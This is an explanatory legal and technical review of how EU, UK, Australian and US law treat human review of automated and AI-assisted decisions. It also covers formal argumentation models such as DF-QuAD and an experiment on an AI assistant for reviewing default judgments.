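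The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox describes them in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, an organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it provides the four safeguards in the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

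A British agency whose officials rubber-stamp demands for repayment breaks these rules if it assumes that their signatures count as meaningful involvement and so fails to offer the claimant the safeguards. Rubber-stamping alone does not break them. In the EU, the agency would also need a law authorising it to automate the decision.

A person who reconsiders an automated decision can rubber-stamp it too. Where the UK's separate rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), require meaningful human involvement in reconsidering a decision, an authority must consider how far the new conclusion also comes from profiling. An officer who only looked up the same risk score again would probably not satisfy the rules.

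The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. As adopted in 2024, its Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, and helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. A provider can avoid these duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. Providers of summarising software may well argue this, even though the official may read only the summary.

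Agencies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs software in late 2026 and does not significantly change its design could use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

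### What the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

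In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the company cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. The word "actually" suggests that, for these decisions, EU law requires faithful explanations, not merely plausible ones.

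An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the system gave her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice was more concerned with whether she could understand the answer, and held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

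Short explanations of this kind are easier to use but harder to verify. The Court partly addressed this problem by ruling that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

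In the overpayment case, the agency could tell the claimant that its program would have found no overpayment without the deposit. She would then know what to contest, but not why the agency treated a repaid loan as income, because nobody there had considered whether it was. The Court treats the explanation as a way to exercise the rights to express a view and to contest a decision, so the agency must still hear her response.

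The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so a claimant may lose it if an official becomes meaningfully involved, even if the decision still relies mostly on the software's output. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is meant to cover such cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. A person who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that having a human in the loop does not remove this right. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right.

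It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 applies simply because her agency's system is listed in Annex III. The agency could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that the Act exempts systems already in use from almost all of its rules until their design changes or their own deadline arrives. The agency's reading seems to fit the text better, but a court could disagree.

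Judges have an older duty to state reasons, which European courts derive from the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They must answer the arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument a party makes. How much they must write depends on the case, and sometimes they may adopt a lower court's reasoning. At the European level the duty is formal, so a judgment can satisfy it even if its reasons are wrong. Brazil and Mexico demand more detailed and robust reasoning.

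The duty to give reasons serves three goals. Reasons support the legitimacy of judges, who are often unelected, by showing that they relied on the law and not on personal preference. They make the decision transparent, so the losing party can judge whether to appeal. They also make judges accountable for how they use their discretion. A language model's draft can meet the formal duty while serving these goals badly. If a judge adopts a sentence length proposed by software without knowing how it was calculated, the judgment may give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the calculation. That leaves the losing party unable to challenge the calculation and the judge unable to defend it.

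The European duty to state reasons does not expressly require judges to disclose that they used AI. Article 50 of the AI Act may require disclosure when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest, which could include judgments. But disclosure is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a judgment has a good claim to this exception, although it is unclear whether correcting only the spelling counts as review.

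### Whether the decision-maker has to think

Australian law provides a direct ground for challenging a decision when an official signs reasons without considering the arguments those reasons answer. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a statute required a minister to consider representations about protecting land sacred to Aboriginal women from a proposed development. He relied on a summary of key representations, and the Federal Court held that this did not count as considering them.

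Pasquale quotes two of the judges, whose accounts differ slightly. Justice Burchett allowed staff to help the minister find out what the documents contained, provided that the minister then evaluated the arguments himself. Justice Kiefel was stricter, reasoning that a minister who read only a summary would be considering "someone else's view" of the representations, when Parliament had required him to form his own. Justice Burchett's account leaves more room for software that helps an official find the relevant passages, but under either account the official may not adopt the software's opinion of what those passages are worth.

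*Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017) shows that evidence of the time spent on a decision can prove that the decision-maker did not properly consider it. The minister had cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on both cases, though the material before him ran to more than 700 pages. The court held that this was too short for the active intellectual process the law required. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), Australia's highest court confirmed that a decision-maker must read, identify, understand and evaluate representations about a visa cancellation. It also warned judges not to use phrases like "active intellectual process" as an excuse to reconsider whether the decision was a good one.

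The UK and Australia also have a rule against fettering discretion, which bars officials with a choice to make from committing in advance to a fixed answer. Yee-Fui Ng, whose book *Combatting the Code* is discussed by Pasquale, thinks the rule could support a challenge to an official who relies too heavily on technology. It would not help much where a statute leaves the official no choice, for example by making every overpayment recoverable. Ng notes that the United States has no equivalent rule.

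American courts concentrate on the explanation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), a rulemaking case, the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court held that an agency must "articulate a satisfactory explanation" that rationally connects the facts it found to its choice. Pasquale suggests that the word "articulate" implies thought, though a single verb seems weak support for that inference.

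In American law, it matters to some extent whether the decision-maker actually considers the case. In *Morgan v United States* in 1936, the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", although it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. An American claimant may therefore have a right to have an official consider her case but find it very hard to prove that the official did not.

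Rules about explanations work best when the mistake is visible in the text. Staff of two American federal judges recently used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. A reader could find those mistakes by checking the orders against the statute and the record, but could not tell in the same way whether a judge had failed to consider an argument.

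### An official who reads only the summary

Suppose the agency asks the claimant about the deposit, and she explains the loan and attaches the earlier bank statement. A language model summarises her reply and drafts a decision stating that her documents "do not establish a loan". The official, who has the authority to reject the draft, reads only the summary of her reply, finds the draft convincing and signs it. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply if each covered the case and, for rules about judges, if a judge had signed the decision.

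| Rule | What matters | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the official's part was a formality, and how strongly the draft determines outcomes | The decision may be solely automated, especially if officials sign nearly every draft; it is then unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Article 22A | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Doubtful, but if it was not, the decision is still lawful with the four safeguards |
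| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | The system may comply even though this official did not check it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Whether the agency relied on a high-risk system's output | The claimant can demand an explanation however carefully the official read |
| European judges' duty to state reasons | Whether the judgment answers the decisive arguments | The judgment passes if it deals with the loan |
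| Australia, *Tickner* | Whether the decision-maker considered the representations | The decision fails |
| United States, *State Farm* | Whether the explanation connects the facts with the outcome | The decision passes if the record supports what the draft says about the statement |

Better drafting software could enable an agency to satisfy the American rule and a court to satisfy the European duty to state reasons. Under the Australian decision in *Tickner*, even a perfect draft would not be enough, because the official would still not have considered the claimant's letter. This applies only where the statute requires that official to consider the letter.

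If the summary and the draft had both left out the loan, the decision would not answer her main argument, so the American and European rules on reasons would also count against it. She could prove the omission by comparing her letter with the decision. In the original example both documents mention the loan, so she would need evidence of what the official did. The agency's software might have logged that the official never opened the bank statement and signed after 40 seconds, which would be stronger evidence than the minister's 43 minutes in *Carrascalao*. But she would have to know about the log and be able to obtain it, and an official who knew about it could open the bank statement without reading it.

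A court can establish what happened in one file, or accept a finding about a general practice, as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA, but it cannot tell from a statute whether reviewers generally behave in the way the rules depend on. Article 14 relies on officials resisting automation bias once they are aware of it, and the European guidelines rely on reviewers using their authority to change a decision when the software is wrong. This problem matters less under *Tickner*, which entitles people to have their representations considered even if the outcome stays the same. Experiments are needed to test whether making officials read the whole file also reduces errors.

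## Formal models of argument and dialogue

A claimant who suspects that nobody considered her letter has to infer this from the written decision or from a log of the files the official opened. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI, have built models that show how each reason affects the result. The computer stores every reason as a separate item, records which other items it counts for or against, and calculates the result by a fixed procedure. When someone adds a reason, anyone can repeat the calculation and see what changed.

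### Dialogue games and attack graphs

In the early 1990s, Thomas Gordon modelled the stage of a civil lawsuit in which the parties exchange written pleadings. In his Pleadings Game, two players assert, concede and deny claims or back them with arguments, and the rules limit how each can reply. The game's main purpose is to identify the issues on which the parties still disagree, so that a court can try only those.

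In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed the argumentation framework, a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack. The graph omits the content of the arguments. Several procedures can determine which arguments to accept. As defined in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), a cautious procedure called grounded semantics first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

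In the overpayment case, the agency argues that it should recover the money because the claimant had undeclared income. She attacks this argument by explaining that the deposit was a repaid loan, and the agency attacks her explanation by pointing out that no document shows a loan. Nothing attacks that last point, so it defeats her explanation and the agency wins. If she then produces the earlier bank statement, it defeats the agency's point about documents, which restores her explanation and defeats the agency's demand.

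If two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, grounded semantics leaves both undecided. Legal models often break such ties with priorities. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how to code a precedent as one rule favouring the plaintiff, one favouring the defendant, and a third that gives one of these rules priority over the other.

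The same calculation can take the form of a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) uses the example of a university database with contradictory entries about a man called Victor. The proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he teaches a graduate course. The opponent replies that he is a teaching assistant on another course, and nobody can be both a researcher and a teaching assistant. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches that other course, so he is a lecturer and cannot be a teaching assistant. The opponent has no reply, so the proponent wins. However, someone arguing that Victor is a teaching assistant could also win from the same database. Winning therefore shows only that a claim is defensible, and an agency using such a model would have to decide whether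 a defensible explanation of the deposit is enough.

### Strengths and the DF-QuAD formula

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework adds support links to Dung's graphs and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any attacks or support are counted. A bank statement can therefore be scored as better evidence than a vague recollection, which Dung's graphs don't allow. The computer starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and adjusts each score in turn until it reaches the claim in dispute.

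One common formula for the adjustment is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) set it out in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into a single attack strength, a. If their strengths are v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, then:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

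The supporters combine in the same way into a support strength, s, and either value is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. Two attackers with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so extra attackers always add something but the total never exceeds 1. An argument with base score b then has the final strength:

- b − b(a − s), if a is at least s;
- b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is greater than a.

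If the attacks on an argument outweigh its support, the argument loses a fraction of its base score. If the support outweighs the attacks, the score rises by a fraction of the difference between the base score and 1.

In the overpayment case, suppose the claim "recover the money" starts with a score of 0.5. The bank record supports it with strength 0.8, and the loan explanation attacks it with strength 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the agency recovers money whenever the score reaches 0.5, the claimant loses.

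She could strengthen her explanation with the earlier bank statement. If the statement supports it at 0.7, the explanation rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. The attack is then slightly stronger than the support, so the claim falls to 0.46 and she wins.

She could also attack the agency's evidence. Suppose instead that she has no earlier statement but shows, with strength 0.7, that the bank record belongs to another account. The record's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24. The attack of 0.6 now exceeds the support by 0.36, and the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.32. This score should not be read as a 32 per cent chance that she owes the money unless someone has checked such scores against outcomes.

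### Who sets the scores

The arithmetic is transparent, but the result depends on the base scores supplied to it. Dejl and colleagues get these scores by prompting a language model directly, because earlier research found that this worked better than more complicated methods. In the first round of the overpayment case, the claimant lost because the loan explanation scored 0.6. She would have won with a score of 0.85, and the model would not have had to give reasons for either score.

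The starting score of the claim and the threshold together determine who bears the burden of proof. If both are 0.5, the parties start level and the stronger side wins. Han and colleagues treat a score of exactly 0.5 as "true", which is harmless in a test of prediction, but an agency using that rule could win without offering any evidence. A designer could put the burden on the agency by starting the claim at 0.3. The original evidence would then raise the score only to 0.44, so the claimant would win without producing a document. Legislatures and courts normally assign the burden of proof, but in such a system a programmer could shift it by changing one number.

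The table shows how other design choices affect the claim after the claimant has shown that the bank record belongs to another account. Scores stay the same unless the table gives a new one.

| Design choice | Final score | Does the agency recover the money? |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 0.32 | No |
| The claim starts at 0.8 | 0.51 | Yes |
| The evidence about the account also attacks the loan explanation | 0.53 | Yes |
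| Another formula, quadratic energy, replaces DF-QuAD | 0.498 | No, by a very small margin |
| Quadratic energy, with the loan explanation at 0.5 | 0.501 | Yes, by a very small margin |

A starting score of 0.8 is realistic if a model has made an initial assessment of the file. Han and colleagues use such an assessment as the claim's starting score, and found that replacing it with a neutral 0.5 made their predictions less accurate. By contrast, when Dejl and colleagues let a model set the starting score, performance fell in all eight pairs of settings they compared, probably because their model scored each option in general, before it was given the individual case. An initial assessment based on the case may well improve prediction, but a person with a right to a hearing could object that the system had begun to decide before she answered.

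The extra attack in the table's third row is also reasonable, because the claimant's explanation of why the money arrived in her account makes little sense if the record belongs to somebody else. But lawyers may plead alternative defences ("it was not my account, and if it was, the money was a loan"), and a court would not order repayment merely on the ground that the first defence undermined the second. DF-QuAD does order repayment in this case, because the weakened bank record, at 0.24, still outweighs the weakened explanation, at 0.18. A designer would have to model alternative defences separately to prevent this.

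Several of these researchers also use quadratic energy, a formula that makes small differences between attack and support matter less. With the loan explanation at 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.37 and the claimant would win comfortably, but under quadratic energy she would narrowly lose. Few claimants would think to contest the choice of formula, even though it can change the outcome.

### Contesting a weight, a score or a rule

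A person can contest such a graph by adding an argument, as the claimant did, or by changing a number. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which each link has its own weight between 0 and 1. An argument's base score expresses how credible it is, and a link's weight expresses how relevant the argument is to the point it attacks or supports. The paper defines the "contestability problem" as finding weights that give a claim a desired strength.

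Their algorithm changes each weight slightly, measures how much the final score moves, and adjusts all the weights in the direction that brings the score closer to the target. It repeats this until the score is within 0.01 of the target. They tested it on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, 100 graphs for each size, and it always succeeded. Each target was midway between the lowest and highest scores the graph allowed, so a solution always existed. The experiment shows that the mathematics works, but it did not involve legal rules or people with something to contest.

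The paper's main example is a film recommendation that a user thinks is too favourable. Users can reasonably ask a recommender to match their tastes, but a party to a legal case is not entitled to weights that produce the outcome she wants. In law, the method is more useful for finding out what a decision depends on. In the first round of the overpayment case, it would show that the claimant wins if the link from the bank record to the claim has a weight below 0.75. She would then need a legal reason for lowering it, such as that a deposit proves she received money but not that she earned it.

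Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval so that a correction can carry over to later cases, whereas changing weights in one case leaves the next claimant with the same problem. A language model uses policy documents to list the possible decisions and build a general graph of arguments for and against each one, with the conditions under which each argument applies. For an individual case, a model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD calculates the scores. Correcting an argument in the general graph changes the result for every later case where that argument applies.

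The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped to write the rules that determined the correct recommendations. ArgEval's agreement with those recommendations ranged from 44 to 88 per cent, depending on the language model and settings. To test contestation, the researchers took a version that scored 80 per cent and examined its advice for one elderly patient. They adjusted several base scores for one course of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions that the system used to decide whether surgery was suitable. Agreement across the full set of patients then rose to 88 per cent.

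This is the best evidence that contesting one case can improve others, but the system's designers did the contesting, and they could see the right answer. A benefits claimant would have neither advantage. Her correction could also affect people outside her case. For example, if she persuades the agency to give less weight to private deposits, other claimants who were paid privately may benefit too. The agency would be changing its policy through one appeal, so someone with authority over the policy should approve the change.

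### A legal dispute in plain English

ABDA-NL (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) uses rules and priorities rather than numerical strengths. Its most detailed example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a California case about a valuable baseball that one spectator, Popov, almost caught and another, Hayashi, picked up after a crowd attacked Popov. The model of the case has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the program builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule makes an exception for inconsistent testimony.

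To see why the program accepts or rejects a conclusion, a user can explore a discussion between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent has to show that something must be the case, while the opponent only has to show that a counter-argument could hold. The user can also switch off an assumption, after previewing which conclusions would change. In the standard version of *Popov v. Hayashi*, the program concludes that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball. It reaches no conclusion about splitting the proceeds until the user activates an assumption about equity, and then marks an equal split as undecided. The judge ordered an equal split, so a user who wants the program to reach his decision has to change something else as well. The program shows that further choice but can't determine whether it was right.

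The language model answers questions about the case, and the server checks its quotations against the source documents. It also translates a user's plain-English request into a formal rule, which takes effect only after the user has seen and approved it. The argumentation program alone calculates which conclusions stand. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the same request can produce different rules on different occasions. A claimant might not realise that "a repaid loan is normally not income" and "a repaid loan is never income" will behave differently when the agency raises an exception.

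The courtroom simulation by Steging and colleagues has almost the opposite design, because no formal rule connects the arguments of the plaintiff and defendant models to the judgment. Nothing in the system checks whether an argument is valid, and the judge model may accept a point and then ignore it in the decision. The roles affected what kind of mistakes the system made. When a single model answered the questions, 82 per cent of its errors were a "no" where the correct answer was "yes". In the courtroom simulation, this share fell to 66 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed much the same. If "yes" means that a claimant owes money, such a change would mean that fewer errors harm the agency and more harm claimants. Steging and colleagues suggest combining the agents with formal argumentation in future work.

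Han and colleagues' results suggest that this combination will not automatically improve accuracy. They tested methods on six collections of debates, including US Supreme Court cases where the task was to predict whether the petitioner had won. An older method, ArgLLM, has a language model generate and score arguments for and against an answer, then applies a formula such as DF-QuAD. It was right about 66 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent when the researchers just asked the model for an answer. Their own method reached 78 per cent by building the arguments around the people who spoke in the debates. On the Supreme Court cases, their method reached 81 per cent, but asking the model five times and taking the majority answer reached 83.6 per cent.

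An agency might still accept slightly lower accuracy for a result that people can inspect and challenge. But the agents representing the speakers could add reasons the speakers had never given. In a real case, a party could lose because of a weak argument that a computer had invented for her.

### Questioning enforcement software

Many programs that affect people's rights have no graph of arguments. In *Dialogues with algorithms* (2023), Joost Joosten discusses rule-based software for law enforcement, such as programs that calculate fines from a lorry's tachograph, the device that records driving and rest times. Joosten argues that the authorities can question a human official about the reasons for a decision, but usually can't question software this way. This lack of dialogue can violate people's rights and legal principles such as transparency and contestability.

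Joosten thinks formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to prove properties of programs, make some dialogues easy to obtain. A lorry driver might ask which rest period was too short, or whether the fine would disappear if a ferry crossing counted as rest. The program can answer either question by tracing or rerunning one calculation. It is much harder to answer whether any lawful pattern of driving would lead to a fine, because the program may have to search an enormous number of patterns. Joosten notes this tension between how much people can ask and what a computer can feasibly work out.

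Software that answers such questions would help the driver prepare a challenge, but its answers would not change the fine. The dialectical exchange that Sarra calls for also requires someone who can decide that the ferry crossing should have counted.

### Errors between the letter and the graph

Any system that starts from ordinary text must first turn that text into arguments, and a mistake at this stage can defeat the claimant even if the calculation that follows is correct. Suppose a language model reads "my friend paid me back" as "my friend paid me" and records the claimant's letter as support for the agency at 0.6. Combined with the bank record, the support is 0.92, and the claim rises to 0.96. The formula has been applied correctly, but the misreading has made her explanation greatly weaken her position.

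*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking every argument in a graph to the passage it came from. The claimant could then click on the supposed support, find her own sentence and report the mistake. Links do not reveal an argument that the model missed. She would notice the omission only if the agency showed her the whole graph before deciding, much as parties in some AI-assisted arbitrations check a summary of their case. The paper also cites research in which models did well on separate argument-writing tasks but worse when the tasks followed one another, because early errors carried over.

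Coded rules can be wrong in the same way. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), which proposes contesting decisions through formal rules, accepts that programmers have to capture the norms accurately. It expects this to be difficult when a norm requires broad knowledge of the world or reasoning about causes. Even a simple-looking term like "income" is hard to code, because the programmer has to distinguish between a repaid loan, a gift, and wages that an employer has disguised as either.

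Dejl and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful explanations. This is true of the last step, because the graph contains everything that DF-QuAD used to reach the result, but not of the earlier step in which a language model assigned 0.6 to the loan explanation. An agency that disclosed the graph would meet part of the duty set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but it could tell a claimant little about where the 0.6 came from.

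Even a correct calculation would not be a legal decision. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, explains that under the rule of law an independent third party makes the final decision about what legal effect the law has. A score of 0.32 does not cancel a debt unless someone with authority decides to cancel it. An official who simply adopted the score would also fail the *Tickner* test. The graph could help the official consider the claimant's letter by showing which points are in dispute, provided the official also reads the letter.

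### Who can afford to argue

A system that responds to new reasons gives an advantage to whoever can produce more of them. DF-QuAD treats attackers as if they were independent, so ten weak arguments of strength 0.15 have a combined strength of about 0.80, the same as the bank record. An agency could use a language model to write ten versions of the point that large deposits often turn out to be earnings. Unless someone merges them, the claimant has to answer each one. She could use a language model to write ten replies, but the outcome would then depend partly on whose software was better.

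Plain-English systems such as ABDA-NL spare claimants from writing formal logic, but claimants still have to know that the earlier bank statement matters, find it, and understand which point it answers. Someone who is ill, frightened of the agency or unable to read its language well may do better with a ten-minute phone call to an official who asks the right question. The official could enter the answer into the graph afterwards.

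The graph also may not save the official time. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system. They also ask how easily people can find mistakes in a graph, and whether people and AI together make fewer errors than either does alone. These questions matter more to an agency than an algorithm's success rate on random graphs.

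### Use on real decisions

None of these systems was tested on a live legal decision or with a person whose rights depended on the result. Han and colleagues predicted the outcomes of Supreme Court cases that had already been decided. ABDA-NL reconstructs a real case, *Popov v. Hayashi*, after the judgment. ArgEval's patients were invented, and Steging and colleagues used examination questions and other benchmarks. Prajescu and Confalonieri, who argue that argumentation is the best foundation for explainable legal AI, list testing in judicial settings as future work.

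Argumentation models have come closest to real use in policing. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) reports that the Netherlands Police had implemented several argumentation-based applications for high-volume tasks. Its simplified example concerns a complaint about a possibly fraudulent web shop. The complaint normally leads to an investigation unless the complainant withdraws it, but a withdrawal does not count if the police already know the shop's owner. New facts can therefore change the result and then reverse it, as in Dung's graphs. These applications assist the police and do not decide cases between parties.

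According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024), the same kind of argumentation program can run behind police chatbots, dashboards, search tools and to-do lists. Police experts need to be able to update the to-do list's rules without help from an argumentation specialist. All four systems need further evaluation. The developers of the system behind the web-shop example were not allowed to publish it, so the public cannot examine its rules. A shop owner could dispute a fact about the shop but would have no way to argue that a rule was wrong.

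## Controlled experiments with AI-assisted legal reviewers

To measure how often officials notice that a machine's recommendation is wrong, researchers need cases whose right answers they know, and reviewers whom they randomly assign to work with or without the software. This rate can't be learned from a statute that requires officials to review recommendations, or from a formal model of how the machine calculates its recommendations. Few such experiments have used legal decisions. The most detailed one concerns American debt cases in which the defendant never responds.

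### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If a defendant ignores a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files the researchers sampled averaged 55 pages. Since nobody argues for the defendant, this check is the main protection against a bad claim.

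The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Three law students checked each case independently, taking 14 minutes on average, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. By this standard, the court should have refused 4 per cent of the judgments outright, for example because the plaintiff had sued too late. It should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent and required the plaintiff to amend its papers in 32 per cent. At a 4 per cent error rate, the court would wrongly grant 1,200 of 30,000 requests a year.

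These shares are rough. An earlier version of the research, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), covered 100 cases and found that 4 per cent needed a reduction, less than half the later figure.

The team then built the Default Assistant, which checks a file against seven requirements. Software converts the scanned documents into text and stores it page by page. For each part of a requirement, the program retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and the language model GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables it needs. The program searches the original file for each one, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with text copied from the file. The model then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites the quotations. Staff make the decision, and can click on a citation to see the original page, usually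 with the passage highlighted.

This procedure makes it hard for the model to support a recommendation with an invented quotation, but it does not guarantee that a real quotation supports the conclusion or that the program retrieved every relevant page.

### What the assistant improved

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Everyone used the same online checklist, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. That group was 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9 per cent faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half over all seven.

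| Requirement | What the reviewer checks | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | Evidence supports the date, and the plaintiff sued within four years | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | Evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | Evidence supports the last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
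| Chain of title | Evidence shows each sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to debt | A contract or statement shows that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | Someone who knows the records signed under penalty of perjury | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Consistency | The plaintiff requests no more than its complaint claimed | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

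The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address, each a single fact that reviewers have to search many pages to find. The assistant saved little time on the agreement to the debt, which reviewers can find in one place, or on the chain of title, which takes more reasoning.

Students with the assistant judged the most serious defects more accurately, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, which helps debt buyers. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews analysed concerned a case with a defect serious enough for refusal. The published rates imply that students working alone caught eight of these, and students with the assistant caught nine. The share of cases without such a defect that students wrongly rejected on these grounds fell from 18 to 9 per cent, or by about 17 reviews. Defendants benefited more where the plaintiff had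 asked for too much money. Students working alone noticed this in 11 of 18 reviews, and students with the assistant noticed it in 17.

Unlike the students, who raised false alarms, the court misses defective requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, it refused none on these requirements, although the audit found serious defects in six. A tool that reduces false alarms would do little for the court, which raises almost none. One extra refusal among 11 is too little evidence to show whether the tool would help court staff catch more bad claims.

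The setting also differed from the court in ways that could skew the results in either direction. The students were new to the task, while court staff may have handled hundreds of such cases. But the students had ten minutes per case, compared with four for staff, and they followed an explicit checklist, which may itself improve accuracy. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court under normal conditions.

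The task was also narrower than most adjudication. Nobody had to judge a witness's honesty or decide whether unusual circumstances called for an exception. The reviewers saw only what the plaintiff had filed, so neither they nor the assistant could detect that a defendant had already paid.

### Counting the errors that reviewers accept

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept. This measure can overstate the harm the software does, because reviewers would have made some of the same mistakes without it. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong recommendations and reviewers accept eight of them, or 40 per cent. If reviewers who never saw the recommendations got five of the same 20 questions wrong, the assistant caused only about three of the eight errors.

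One solution is to use easy questions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts how often participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public followed wrong AI advice on identification tasks at the easiest level. The West Point participants followed it less often. Worledge and colleagues used the other solution, a comparison group. For each wrong recommendation, they checked whether students with the assistant had corrected it and whether students without the assistant had answered correctly.

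Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but on those questions they tended to do slightly worse than students who had not seen the wrong recommendation. The effect was small for each requirement but appeared across several of them. It is also hard to estimate because the assistant was seldom wrong. Its accuracy implies about 27 wrong recommendations on the payment date and only about four on the sworn declaration. The assistant's correct recommendations prevented more student errors than over-reliance on its wrong ones caused.

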